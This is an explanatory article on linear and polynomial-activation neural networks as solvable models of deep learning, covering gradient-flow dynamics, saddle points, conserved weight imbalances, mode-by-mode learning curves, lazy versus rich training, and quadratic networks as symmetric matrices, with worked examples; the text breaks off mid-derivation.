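# Linear and polynomial-activation networks as simplified models of deep learning: what they capture and what they miss

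## What are linear and polynomial networks, and why study them?

Linear and polynomial networks are simplified neural networks that theorists use to study deep learning. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. A fixed nonlinear function between layers, called the activation function, lets the network represent complicated relationships but also makes its training very hard to analyse. A linear network omits the activation function, and a polynomial network uses a polynomial, such as squaring, as the activation function. With either simplification, mathematicians can often work out exactly how the weights change during training, which they can rarely do for networks in practical use. The simplified networks are less realistic, and much of the research on them concerns how far the findings also apply to practical networks.

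### Layers, weights and training

Take a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. The input x is a list of numbers. Each hidden unit multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products to get a single number z, and applies the activation function φ to z. Some networks also add a constant, the bias, to z first. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. If the rows of a matrix W_1 hold the hidden units' weights and a second matrix W_2 holds the output weights, the network computes

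f(x) = W_2 φ(W_1 x).

Deeper networks repeat the pattern with more matrices. Linear and polynomial networks are usually compared with ReLU networks, whose activation, max(0, z), leaves positive z unchanged and sets negative z to zero.

Training starts from initial weights, usually small and random, and adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is half the average squared error. The gradient collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope. Theorists often let the step size shrink to zero. In this limit, called gradient flow, the weights follow a smooth path described by the differential equation dw/dt = −(slope of the loss in w).

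Singular values and rank come up constantly. Any matrix takes a set of perpendicular input directions, scales each by some factor, and maps them to a set of perpendicular output directions. These factors are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is also the number of independent directions in the output. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, so its rank is 2. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1 and all its outputs fall on a single line.

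### The two definitions

Removing every φ gives a linear network, f(x) = W_L ... W_1 x, where L is the number of weight matrices. In *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, Cohen and Razin (2024) call these networks trivial in expressiveness, because they can only compute linear maps, but far from trivial to train.

For polynomial networks, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, take φ(z) = z^r and allow a different power r in each layer. Stacking layers multiplies the powers, so three hidden layers of squaring give a polynomial of degree 8. With one hidden layer of two squaring units, three inputs and no biases, an output has the form

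b_1 (a_11 x_1 + a_12 x_2 + a_13 x_3)² + b_2 (a_21 x_1 + a_22 x_2 + a_23 x_3)².

Theorists call a network with squaring activations a quadratic network. Doubling one unit's a-weights and dividing its b-weight by four leaves the network's function unchanged. For a ReLU unit, dividing the b-weight by two is enough, because max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z). An activation function is homogeneous if scaling its input by any positive number scales its output by a fixed power of that number.

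### The smallest example

Give a linear network one input, one hidden unit and one output, so that f(x) = w_2 w_1 x, and ask it to reproduce its input: the target is x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

L = (w_2 w_1 − 1)² / 2,

and its two gradients are

∂L/∂w_1 = w_2 (w_2 w_1 − 1) and ∂L/∂w_2 = w_1 (w_2 w_1 − 1).

Under gradient flow, w_1 therefore changes at rate w_2 (1 − w_2 w_1) and w_2 at rate w_1 (1 − w_2 w_1), so each weight's speed is proportional to the size of the other. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the dynamical feedback principle and contrast it with the one-layer model f(x) = wx, where w changes at rate 1 − w, which depends only on the remaining error.

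The difference is large when the weights are small. Suppose w_1 = w_2 = 0.01, so that the network computes 0.0001x. The product w_2 w_1 grows at a rate of about 0.0002. In a one-layer model that starts from the same function, w = 0.0001, the weight grows at a rate of about 1, or about 5,000 times faster. As the two small weights grow, they speed up each other's growth until the shrinking error slows them down. The two-layer model therefore learns slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, whereas the one-layer model learns fastest at the start.

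Both gradients vanish at w_1 = w_2 = 0, so gradient descent started there never moves, although the loss is 1/2 and a perfect solution exists. Moving both weights to a small value ε lowers the loss to (ε² − 1)²/2, while moving one to ε and the other to −ε raises it to (ε² + 1)²/2. A point like this, with zero gradient but some direction that still lowers the loss, is a saddle point. Weights that start close to zero and exactly on the line w_2 = −w_1 converge to it, while weights that start near the line move past it slowly and then away.

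The loss is also non-convex, meaning it is not shaped like a single bowl. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve the problem perfectly, but the point halfway between them is the saddle. The one-layer loss, (w − 1)²/2, is a bowl with a single lowest point and no saddle. Cohen and Razin give a general argument for non-convexity. With two or more layers, the gradient at all-zero weights is always zero, and in a convex loss any point with zero gradient is a best solution. The loss therefore cannot be convex unless the best answer is to output zero for every input.

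During gradient flow, w_1 times its speed equals w_2 times its speed, so the difference w_1² − w_2² never changes. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, traced this conserved quantity to a symmetry in which multiplying one weight by a number and dividing the other by it leaves the network's output unchanged. Weights with w_1² = w_2² are called balanced. For matrices, the condition is W_2^T W_2 = W_1 W_1^T, where T swaps rows and columns, and training that starts from tiny weights satisfies it almost exactly.

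For positive inputs, the ReLU network f(x) = w_2 max(0, w_1 x) follows these equations only while w_1 is positive. If w_1 is negative, the unit outputs zero for every input, so both gradients are zero and the loss stays at 1/2, whereas the linear network has no such region of weights where training stops.

### Linear is not linearised

Linear networks are easy to confuse with linearised networks, a different simplification with a nearly identical name. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, separate them by asking what the model is linear in. A linear network is linear in the data x and nonlinear in the weights. A linearised network starts from an ordinary nonlinear network and keeps only the first-order terms of its expansion around the initial weights:

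f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0),

where θ stands for all the weights, θ_0 for their starting values and ∇f for the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. This model is linear in the weights, up to a constant, and can be as nonlinear in x as the original network.

| Model | Formula with one hidden layer | Linear in the input? | Linear in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
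| Linear network | W_2 W_1 x | yes | no |
| Quadratic network | W_2 (W_1 x)², each entry squared | no | no |
| ReLU network | W_2 max(0, W_1 x) | no | no |
| Linearised ReLU network | the expansion above | no | yes |

In the two-weight example, how well the linearised model approximates the real network depends on the starting weights. If training starts at w_1 = 10 and w_2 = 0, the real network fits the target perfectly with w_1 at 10.0005 and w_2 just under 0.1, and the linearised model gives practically the same answer. If both weights start at 0.1, the linearised model fits the target when both reach 5.05, but the real network with those weights computes about 25.5x instead of x. Training the real network itself would have stopped with both weights at 1.

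In the first kind of training, which theorists call lazy, the weights barely move and the hidden features, here the value w_1 x, stay as they were. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. ReLU networks can train either way. Simon and colleagues repeat a 2019 experiment by Chizat and others in which a ReLU network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a smaller one. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, its weights hardly move even though the loss drops. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the smaller network's weights.

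Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Make Haste Slowly* that lazy networks tend to generalise worse to new data than networks that learn features, while linear networks learn features but lack the nonlinearity that real tasks need.

### What the simplifications give up

A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a single linear layer can compute any function that a hundred-layer linear network can. Linear networks cannot compute even the "exclusive or" function, which returns 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear map that returns 1 for each of the first two inputs must return 2 for their sum, (1, 1). One squaring unit can compute the function as (x_1 − x_2)², and two ReLU units can compute it as max(0, x_1 − x_2) + max(0, x_2 − x_1).

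Polynomial networks have a subtler limit, which follows from the best-known form of the universal approximation theorem, proved by Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and an activation function from a very broad class that includes every continuous function. With enough hidden units, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

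The "only if" half has a short proof. If φ is a polynomial of degree k, every hidden unit outputs a polynomial in x of degree at most k, whatever its weights and bias. The network's output is a sum of these polynomials, so its degree is also at most k, however many units the network has. For instance, a squaring network of any width differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1.

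For the other half, suppose φ is smooth. Subtracting two units whose weights differ slightly, and scaling up the result, approximates the derivative of φ(wx + b) with respect to w. Repeating this k times and setting w to zero leaves x^k times the k-th derivative of φ at b. If φ is not a polynomial, then for each k some b makes that derivative nonzero. The network can therefore approximate every power of x, and so any continuous function, since polynomials can approximate any continuous function. Leshno and colleagues extend the argument to activations with kinks and jumps, which covers ReLU. They also stress that the bias is essential. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), so it cannot closely approximate x² on that interval.

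The theorem concerns a fixed depth, at which a network with a polynomial activation can only produce polynomials of bounded degree. The bound disappears if depth is unlimited. Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, proved that any polynomial activation other than a straight line then suffices for universal approximation, even with only n + m + 2 units per layer for n inputs and m outputs. With squaring, the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 lets two units compute a product, and enough layers of multiplication can build any polynomial. Linear networks gain nothing here, since their activation is a straight line, which Kidger and Lyons exclude.

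### What they gain

In exchange, theorists get equations they can solve. For suitable data and starting weights, Saxe and colleagues found a formula for the whole course of training in a linear network. Exact solutions like this usually assume gradient flow, simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator (a mass on a spring) and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly and use to build intuition about much messier systems. They argue that linear networks keep many behaviours of deep learning, such as loss surfaces with many saddle points, long plateaus followed by sudden transitions, and a strong dependence on the initial weights. Nam and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should exhaust models of this kind before turning to nonlinear activations, which is a contested position.

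The harmonic oscillator is useful because nearly every smooth energy curve looks like a parabola close to its lowest point. Linear networks similarly approximate many nonlinear networks when the weights are small. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expands networks around zero weights, close to where training usually begins. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation satisfying φ(0) = 0, the leading term is φ'(0) W_2 W_1 x, a linear network multiplied by the slope of φ at zero. If that slope is not zero, as with the S-shaped activation tanh, the network starts out behaving like a linear one.

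This argument does not apply to ReLU, because the theorem requires a function that is three times continuously differentiable and ReLU has a kink at zero. Shrinking the weights does not smooth out the kink, because ReLU is homogeneous and so has the same shape at every scale. The expansion also leaves out things that matter in practice. Language models use attention heads to weigh some words of a text more heavily than others, but the weights that do this selecting are absent from the leading term, where the head only averages its inputs.

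### Relatives in use

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) groups linear networks with diagonal networks and low-rank matrix factorisation as models whose training is nonlinear but still tractable.

A diagonal linear network gives each input number its own pair of weights, f(x) = a_1 b_1 x_1 + ... + a_d b_d x_d, so it is many copies of the two-weight example side by side. Theorists use it to study implicit regularisation, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. When the starting weights are small, gradient flow tends towards sparse solutions, in which most products a_i b_i are close to zero. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) connects this to the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) links the course of training to the lasso, a standard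 statistical method that penalises large coefficients, and finds that stopping earlier gives a sparser model.

Matrix factorisation approximates a given matrix by a product W_2 W_1, often from only some of its entries. A hidden layer narrower than the matrix limits the rank of the product. Ziyin and colleagues count seventeen solvable models, including diagonal and quadratic networks, as instances of their quadratic form.

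Gated deep linear networks come closest to ReLU networks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduced them as linear networks with switches that turn parts of the network on or off for each input. The whole network computes a nonlinear function, but each active pathway is linear. A ReLU unit works in much the same way, since max(0, z) equals z times a switch that is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. Jarvis and colleagues use this to show that every ReLU network has an equivalent gated linear network that produces the same output throughout training. However, the researcher has to supply the switches. Copying them from the ReLU network for each unit and input always works but explains little, so the method is useful only when a few switching patterns cover the whole dataset.

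## How does a deep linear network learn?

A linear network that starts from small weights learns the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later. It learns each relationship quickly after a delay. Saxe and colleagues derived the exact formula for this behaviour by turning a large network into separate copies of the two-weight network f(x) = w_2 w_1 x, one for each relationship in the data.

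### Splitting the data into modes

Take a network with two weight matrices, f(x) = W_2 W_1 x, and half the average squared error as the loss. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

dW_1/dt = W_2^T E and dW_2/dt = E W_1^T, where E = Σ_yx − W_2 W_1 Σ_xx.

Training depends on the data only through two matrices of averages, so two datasets with the same averages produce exactly the same training. Each entry of Σ_xx is the average product of two input numbers, and each entry of Σ_yx, the input-output correlation matrix, is the average product of an output number and an input number.

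Saxe and colleagues first assume that the inputs are whitened, which means that different input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. Σ_xx is then the identity matrix, and E simplifies to Σ_yx − W_2 W_1. Training stops changing the weights once W_2 W_1 equals Σ_yx.

Like any matrix, Σ_yx is a sum of simple pieces,

Σ_yx = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...,

where each v is a direction in the input, each u is a direction in the output, and each s is a singular value. Theorists call each piece a mode and s its strength. If the task is y_1 = 3x_1 and y_2 = x_2, for example, the modes have strengths 3 and 1, and each one links a single input to a single output.

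The next step is to measure inputs along the v directions and outputs along the u directions. This rotation leaves the squared error unchanged. For mode i, let p_i be the list of weights from its input direction to the hidden units, and q_i the list of weights from the hidden units to its output direction. The network's own strength in that mode is p_i·q_i, the sum of the products of matching entries. In these terms gradient flow gives

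dp_i/dt = (s_i − p_i·q_i) q_i − Σ_{j≠i} (p_i·q_j) q_j,

and the same equation with p and q exchanged. The first term moves the network's strength in mode i towards s_i. The remaining sum is interference from other modes that use the same hidden units, and it makes the equations hard to solve.

Interference disappears if the modes use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues therefore assume starting weights with this property, in which p_i and q_i also point the same way. Gradient flow preserves the arrangement, so it holds throughout training. Only the lengths of p_i and q_i still change, and if w_1 and w_2 stand for those lengths, then

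dw_1/dt = w_2 (s − w_2 w_1) and dw_2/dt = w_1 (s − w_2 w_1).

These are the equations of the two-weight network with a target of s instead of 1. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network cannot represent them all, and after training it represents the strongest ones.

### The logistic curve

Let a = w_2 w_1 be the network's strength in one mode. By the product rule, a grows at the rate (w_1² + w_2²)(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, w_1² + w_2² is 2a, and

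da/dt = 2a (s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows exponentially until it nears a limit. To solve it, look at the ratio a/(s − a), the learned part of the mode divided by the part still missing. Its logarithm increases at the constant rate 2s. Writing a_0 for the starting strength and rearranging gives

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a_0 − 1) e^(−2st)).

The strength reaches half of its target when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at t = ln(s/a_0 − 1)/(2s). The time a mode needs is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s and depends only logarithmically on the starting strength.

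The formula holds when the inputs are whitened, the starting weights are small, aligned with the modes and equal in size across the two layers, and the steps are small enough for gradient flow to describe training. Time here is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so with a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

### Two modes, worked through

If the modes have strengths 3 and 1, as in the task above, and both start at a_0 = 0.001, the strong mode reaches half strength at t = ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33 and the weak one at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. In a one-layer model, f(x) = Wx, a mode starting from zero follows a(t) = s(1 − e^(−t)), so both modes reach half strength at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

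| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss | Loss of the one-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

While a mode is small, its strength doubles at regular intervals, every 0.12 units of time for the strong mode and every 0.35 for the weak one. Doubling a tiny strength has little effect on the loss, which is why the loss plateaus at first. After five doublings, the strong mode has grown from 0.001 to about 0.03, and the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent. A few doublings later, the strength is comparable to its target, and the same exponential growth removes most of the loss between t = 0.5 and t = 1.5.

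At t = 1.33, when the strong mode has reached half its target, the weak mode has reached only 1.4 per cent of its own. The weak mode contributes 1/2 to the loss until it grows, so the loss stays a little below 0.5 before it falls again.

The second plateau is short in this example, but smaller starting weights lengthen it. A mode takes ln(81)/(2s) units of time to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its target, whatever its starting strength. This is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. With a_0 = 0.000001, the modes reach half strength at 2.49 and 6.91, so the drops take the same time as before but are further apart.

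### What more layers do to the curve

With L weight matrices and equal weights in every layer, the same argument gives

da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a).

One layer gives an exponential approach, two layers give the logistic curve, and three give da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a). A three-layer network learns a mode more slowly than a two-layer one while the mode's strength is below (2/3)³, about 0.30, and faster above that. Extra depth therefore lengthens the plateau and steepens the drop. If the three-layer network also starts each mode at 0.001, the modes reach half strength at 3.14 and 9.14, but the strong mode now needs only 0.46 time units to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength.

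The wait also becomes much more sensitive to the starting weights. It grows with the logarithm of 1/a_0 in a two-layer network and with the cube root of 1/a_0 in a three-layer network. With a_0 = 0.000001, the strong mode reaches half strength at time 2.5 or so with two layers and about 33 with three. Very small starting weights therefore slow learning far more in deep networks, which is one reason Saxe and colleagues recommended starting them from orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1.

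### What stays constant between layers

The two-weight network keeps w_1² − w_2² constant, and whole matrices obey a similar law. Multiply the equation for W_2 by W_2^T on the left and the equation for W_1 by W_1^T on the right:

W_2^T (dW_2/dt) = W_2^T E W_1^T = (dW_1/dt) W_1^T.

Adding each side to its own transpose turns the left side into the rate of change of W_2^T W_2 and the right side into that of W_1 W_1^T. The two rates are equal, so

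W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T

never changes. Nam and colleagues write the network as x^T W_1 W_2, with the matrices in the opposite order, so in their paper the same quantity appears as W_2 W_2^T − W_1^T W_1.

The derivation does not depend on the value of E. It does not require whitened inputs or alignment, and it works for any smooth loss that depends on the weights only through their product. Cohen and Razin prove the result for every pair of neighbouring layers in a linear network of any depth.

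If the difference is zero, the weights are balanced. W_1 and W_2 then have the same singular values, and the output directions of W_1 in the hidden layer match the input directions of W_2. Balance therefore supplies part of the alignment that Saxe and colleagues had to assume. It also lets Cohen and Razin describe training without mentioning the separate layers. For two layers their equation for the product W = W_2 W_1 is

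dW/dt = E (W^T W)^(1/2) + (W W^T)^(1/2) E.

The two square roots have the same singular values as W. They act like a step size that differs by direction, large where W is already large and tiny where W is close to zero. The feedback between two single weights works the same way.

If the weights start at about 0.03, the entries of the constant difference are around 0.001 or less, which is negligible beside the squares of the trained weights in the example, 3 and 1.

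### A matching law for ReLU networks

Much of this law also holds for networks with ReLU activations. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that under gradient flow, the sum of each hidden unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant. Adding this up over a layer's units shows that the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers is constant too. The theorem covers fully connected networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations (leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero). The layer version also covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

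To prove this, let z be a hidden unit's input and φ(z) its output on a single training example, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights changes at the rate −2g φ(z), and the sum of its squared incoming weights changes at the rate −2g φ'(z) z. For ReLU, φ'(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so φ'(z) z equals φ(z) and the two rates are equal.

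The linear law is much stronger because it keeps a whole matrix constant. In a linear network with 100 hidden units, that matrix contains 5,050 separate constants, one for each unit and one for each pair of units. In a ReLU network of the same size, Du and colleagues' law gives only the 100 constants for single units. The laws differ because a linear network can mix its hidden units in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the next layer, whereas a ReLU network generally allows only positive rescaling of each unit.

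When a ReLU network starts from small weights, the norms of its layers' weights also stay similar, even without a penalty to keep them close.

### Imbalance, lazy training and rich training

The constant difference also determines which kind of training takes place. In a single mode, let λ = w_2² − w_1². Because (w_1² + w_2²)² equals λ² + 4a², the growth rate of the mode becomes

da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a).

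With λ = 0 this is the logistic equation. If |λ| is much larger than 2s, the square root is nearly constant and the equation becomes da/dt = |λ|(s − a), which describes a one-layer model with a larger step size. The plateau then disappears, and the network no longer learns the modes in sequence.

If the two modes from before start at a_0 = 0.001 but with λ = 10, both reach half strength at a time of about 0.07. In the strong mode, w_2 grows by only 4 per cent, from 3.16 to 3.29, while w_1 rises from almost zero to 0.91. The factor w_1² + w_2², which measures how strongly the output responds to a gradient step, goes from 10 to 11.7. With balanced weights it would go from 0.002 to 6. The neural tangent kernel generalises this factor to whole networks. It is a table of how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel stays almost fixed in lazy training but changes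 in rich training.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the matrix version of this problem in *From Lazy to Rich*. They assume that the inputs are whitened, that W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T is λ times the identity matrix, and that the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. The starting weights need not be aligned with the modes. As λ goes to zero, each mode follows the S-shaped curve, and for very large positive or negative λ it follows the lazy curve, 1 − e^(−|λ|t). A common random initialisation comes close to satisfying the assumption about λ when the hidden layer is very wide.

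Part of a network can still adapt to the task in the lazy regime. In Dominé and colleagues' solution, the layer with large weights stays close to its initial values, while the layer with small weights learns the structure of the task, as w_1 does in the example. The kernel hardly changes because the layer with small weights contributes so little to it.

The effect of λ also depends on the network's shape. If the input is wider than the output, only a large positive λ produces lazy training, and a large negative λ makes training start lazy and turn rich after a delay. If the output is wider, the signs are reversed.

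The smallest model with such a delay has a single hidden unit, f(x) = w_2 (w_1·x), where w_1 is now a list of weights. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved it for whitened inputs. If w_2 is much larger than w_1, the weights w_1 turn quickly towards the correct direction and training is lazy. If w_1 is much larger, w_2 adjusts quickly but can only rescale w_1·x. To fit the task, w_1 also has to turn, which it does at a speed inversely proportional to the imbalance. Feature learning is fast only when w_1 and w_2 are nearly balanced, and Kunin and colleagues find the same for linear networks with more units and more layers.

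This lesson does not hold for ReLU networks, where the direction of a hidden unit's incoming weights also determines which inputs activate the unit. If the weights are small overall but the outgoing weights are much larger than the incoming ones, the incoming weights change direction very fast. Many units then respond to a different set of inputs, even though no weight moves far. This changes the kernel a great deal, so training is rich where a linear network would train lazily.

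Kunin and colleagues tested this with a wide ReLU network that learned to imitate a narrow one on inputs of 100 numbers. Small weights with this kind of imbalance gave the lowest test error of all the combinations of overall size and imbalance they tried. They also trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, on modular arithmetic, where networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. Shrinking the starting weights of its first layer, which make up less than 6 per cent of the total, made it generalise much sooner. Their theory covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so the evidence for deeper ones is experimental.

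### How closely the curves match simulations

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with two simulated networks. The training data paired each of 32 uncorrelated input patterns with 1,000 output features generated by a branching, tree-like process, a design from their earlier work on how children learn categories. The hidden layer had 32 units, and the formula's starting strength was 0.000001. They plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to nearly the weakest.

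One simulated network was linear but started from small random weights, so its modes were not aligned and could interfere. The other used tanh, which flattens for large inputs. Both learned the modes in the predicted order along similar S-shaped curves, and Saxe and colleagues call the formula a reasonable approximation to both. They also measured how far the simulated half-learning times differed from the predicted ones over 100 random starts, and attribute the delays to interference between modes and the flattening of tanh.

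The random start works so well because p and q mostly align on their own during training. While the weights are tiny, the product p·q is negligible, and each mode follows dp/dt = s q and dq/dt = s p. The sum p + q then grows like e^(st) and the difference p − q shrinks like e^(−st), so p and q soon point in nearly the same direction. For a mode of strength s = 3, the sum grows and the difference shrinks by a factor of about 20 in one unit of time. In a wide hidden layer, the random directions that different modes start with are also nearly perpendicular.

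The match with tanh is limited evidence about deep learning. A tanh network with small weights is nearly linear, so we would expect the formula to fit early in training. Saxe and colleagues say that the later agreement probably depends on the problem, and they do not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network becomes strongly nonlinear. The comparison did not include ReLU.

### Relaxing the assumptions

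Whitened inputs are the least realistic assumption, since the numbers in real data are usually correlated and differ in size. The formula survives one kind of departure. If the directions in which the inputs vary coincide with the input directions of the modes, the modes still separate, and a mode whose input direction has variance d follows

da/dt = 2a (s − d a).

The mode's final strength is s/d, but s alone still determines how fast it grows at the start. Suppose two inputs each need a coefficient of 1 and have variances of 3 and 1. Their modes then have correlation strengths of 3 and 1, and starting from a_0 = 0.001 they reach half strength at times 1.15 and 3.45. A one-layer model also learns the first input sooner, reaching half strength at 0.23 versus 0.69 for the second, because its speed depends on the variance d. Sequential learning can therefore occur without depth, but depth adds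 the plateau and makes learning speed depend on s.

When the inputs vary most in a direction that doesn't match the task, a deep linear network can start by learning the wrong direction. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied inputs that vary much more along one direction than along all others. In their main simulation, the variance was 21 in that direction and 1 elsewhere. The correct weights pointed about 73 degrees away from the high-variance direction, but the input-output correlation was only about 9 degrees from it. Starting from tiny weights, the network first grew along this correlation, about 64 degrees from the correct direction, while the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply. The weights then turned towards the correct direction, and the loss declined smoothly without another plateau.

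Watanabe and colleagues reduced the whole process to two equations, which closely matched a simulation with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units. The second phase disappears if the inputs vary equally in all directions. An exact formula probably can't be derived for general inputs, and Watanabe and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Tarmoun and others to support this.

The equations themselves remain simple to write down. For networks with a single output, any depth and any input covariance, *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives

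dθ/dt = K Σ_xx (β − θ),

where θ is the network's overall weight vector, β is the target and K is a matrix built from the current weights. In a one-layer model K is the identity matrix. With two layers it is the total squared weight of the second layer times the identity, plus W_1^T W_1. The paper also proves that these equations have exactly one solution from any starting point.

Researchers have made the most progress in relaxing the assumption that the starting weights are aligned. For networks with one hidden layer and balanced weights, exact solutions exist without alignment, and a formula by Dominé and colleagues extends them to unbalanced weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reports that when the weights start near zero, the loss typically stays almost flat for stretches of training and drops sharply each time the network learns a new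 singular value.

With steps of ordinary size, the conservation law holds only approximately. In a single mode with remaining error e = s − w_2 w_1, one step of size η multiplies the imbalance w_2² − w_1² by 1 − η²e². With a step size of 0.01 and an error of 3, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.1 per cent per step. Du and colleagues proved that when gradient descent factorises a matrix from small random weights, with steps that shrink over time, the two factors stay nearly balanced and their product comes as close as desired to the target. Kunin and colleagues note that the randomness of small-batch training also breaks the conservation law.

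Linear networks learn the strongest modes first when gradient descent trains them from small weights, but a different optimiser can change this order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) solves the two-layer linear network for ordinary gradient flow and for a spectral version, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon. Spectral gradient descent gives all singular directions of a layer's update the same size. In the aligned setting, the weights of every unfinished mode therefore grow at the same constant speed. If that speed is 1, the strength of each mode is about t² until it reaches its target. In the worked example, the weak mode reaches half strength at 0.68 and the strong mode at 1.19, and neither goes through a long plateau.

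## What changes when the activation function is a polynomial?

A network with squaring units can multiply its inputs together, which no linear network can do. With one hidden layer, it is almost as easy to analyse as a linear network, because a single matrix describes everything it computes. But it can represent only a limited set of functions, and deep networks with polynomial activations are hard to keep stable when they replace ReLU networks.

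### A quadratic network as a matrix

Take one hidden layer of squaring units, one output and no biases. If unit i has incoming weights w_i and outgoing weight a_i, the network computes

f(x) = a_1 (w_1·x)² + a_2 (w_2·x)² + ...

The number w·x equals both x^T w and w^T x, so its square is x^T (w w^T) x. Here w w^T is a table of products, with the j-th entry of w times the k-th entry in row j and column k. Adding up the units gives

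f(x) = x^T M x, where M = a_1 w_1 w_1^T + a_2 w_2 w_2^T + ...

The function is nonlinear in x but linear in M, so learning the network amounts to estimating a symmetric matrix. The coefficient of x_j² is M_jj, and the coefficient of x_j x_k for j ≠ k is M_jk + M_kj.

Different weights can produce the same M. The three units x_1², x_2² and (x_1 + x_2)² add up to 2x_1² + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_2², so M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Every symmetric matrix is also a sum of terms λ v v^T, in which the vectors v, called eigenvectors, are perpendicular and have length 1, and the numbers λ are their eigenvalues. This M has eigenvalues 3 and 1 in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so two units can compute the same function:

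(3/2)(x_1 + x_2)² + (1/2)(x_1 − x_2)².

The smallest number of hidden units that can produce a given M is the rank of M, so a quadratic network with d inputs and one output never needs more than d of them.

### Exclusive or

If true and false are written as 1 and −1, the product x_1 x_2 is −1 when the two inputs differ and 1 when they agree, so computing "exclusive or" means computing this product, up to sign. A linear network must give opposite outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the product is 1 for both. Adding a constant c to the output does not help, because the outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would then add up to 2c, and so would the outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the correct sums are 2 and −2.

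Two squaring units compute the product exactly:

x_1 x_2 = ((x_1 + x_2)² − (x_1 − x_2)²) / 4.

The matrix M for the product has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2. Its rank is 2, so one unit cannot compute the product. The output of a single unit always has the sign of its outgoing weight, but the product can be positive or negative. One unit was enough in the earlier example, where inputs and outputs were 0 and 1, because no output had to be negative.

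A ReLU network cannot compute x_1 x_2 exactly for all real inputs, because its output is a piecewise linear function of its input. It can only approximate a curved surface, and a close approximation takes many linear pieces.

### Training the matrix

*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies a quadratic network that learns to imitate another one. The inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers, the outgoing weights are fixed, positive and equal, and both networks subtract their average output. Under these assumptions, the average squared error is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the entries of M and those of the target matrix M*, so the loss depends on the network only through M.

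Let the columns of W be the units' incoming weights, scaled so that M = W W^T. Leaving out constant factors, gradient flow gives

dW/dt = (M* − M) W, and therefore dM/dt = (M* − M) M + M (M* − M).

If M and M* share an eigenvector, with eigenvalues m and s, the equation for that direction is

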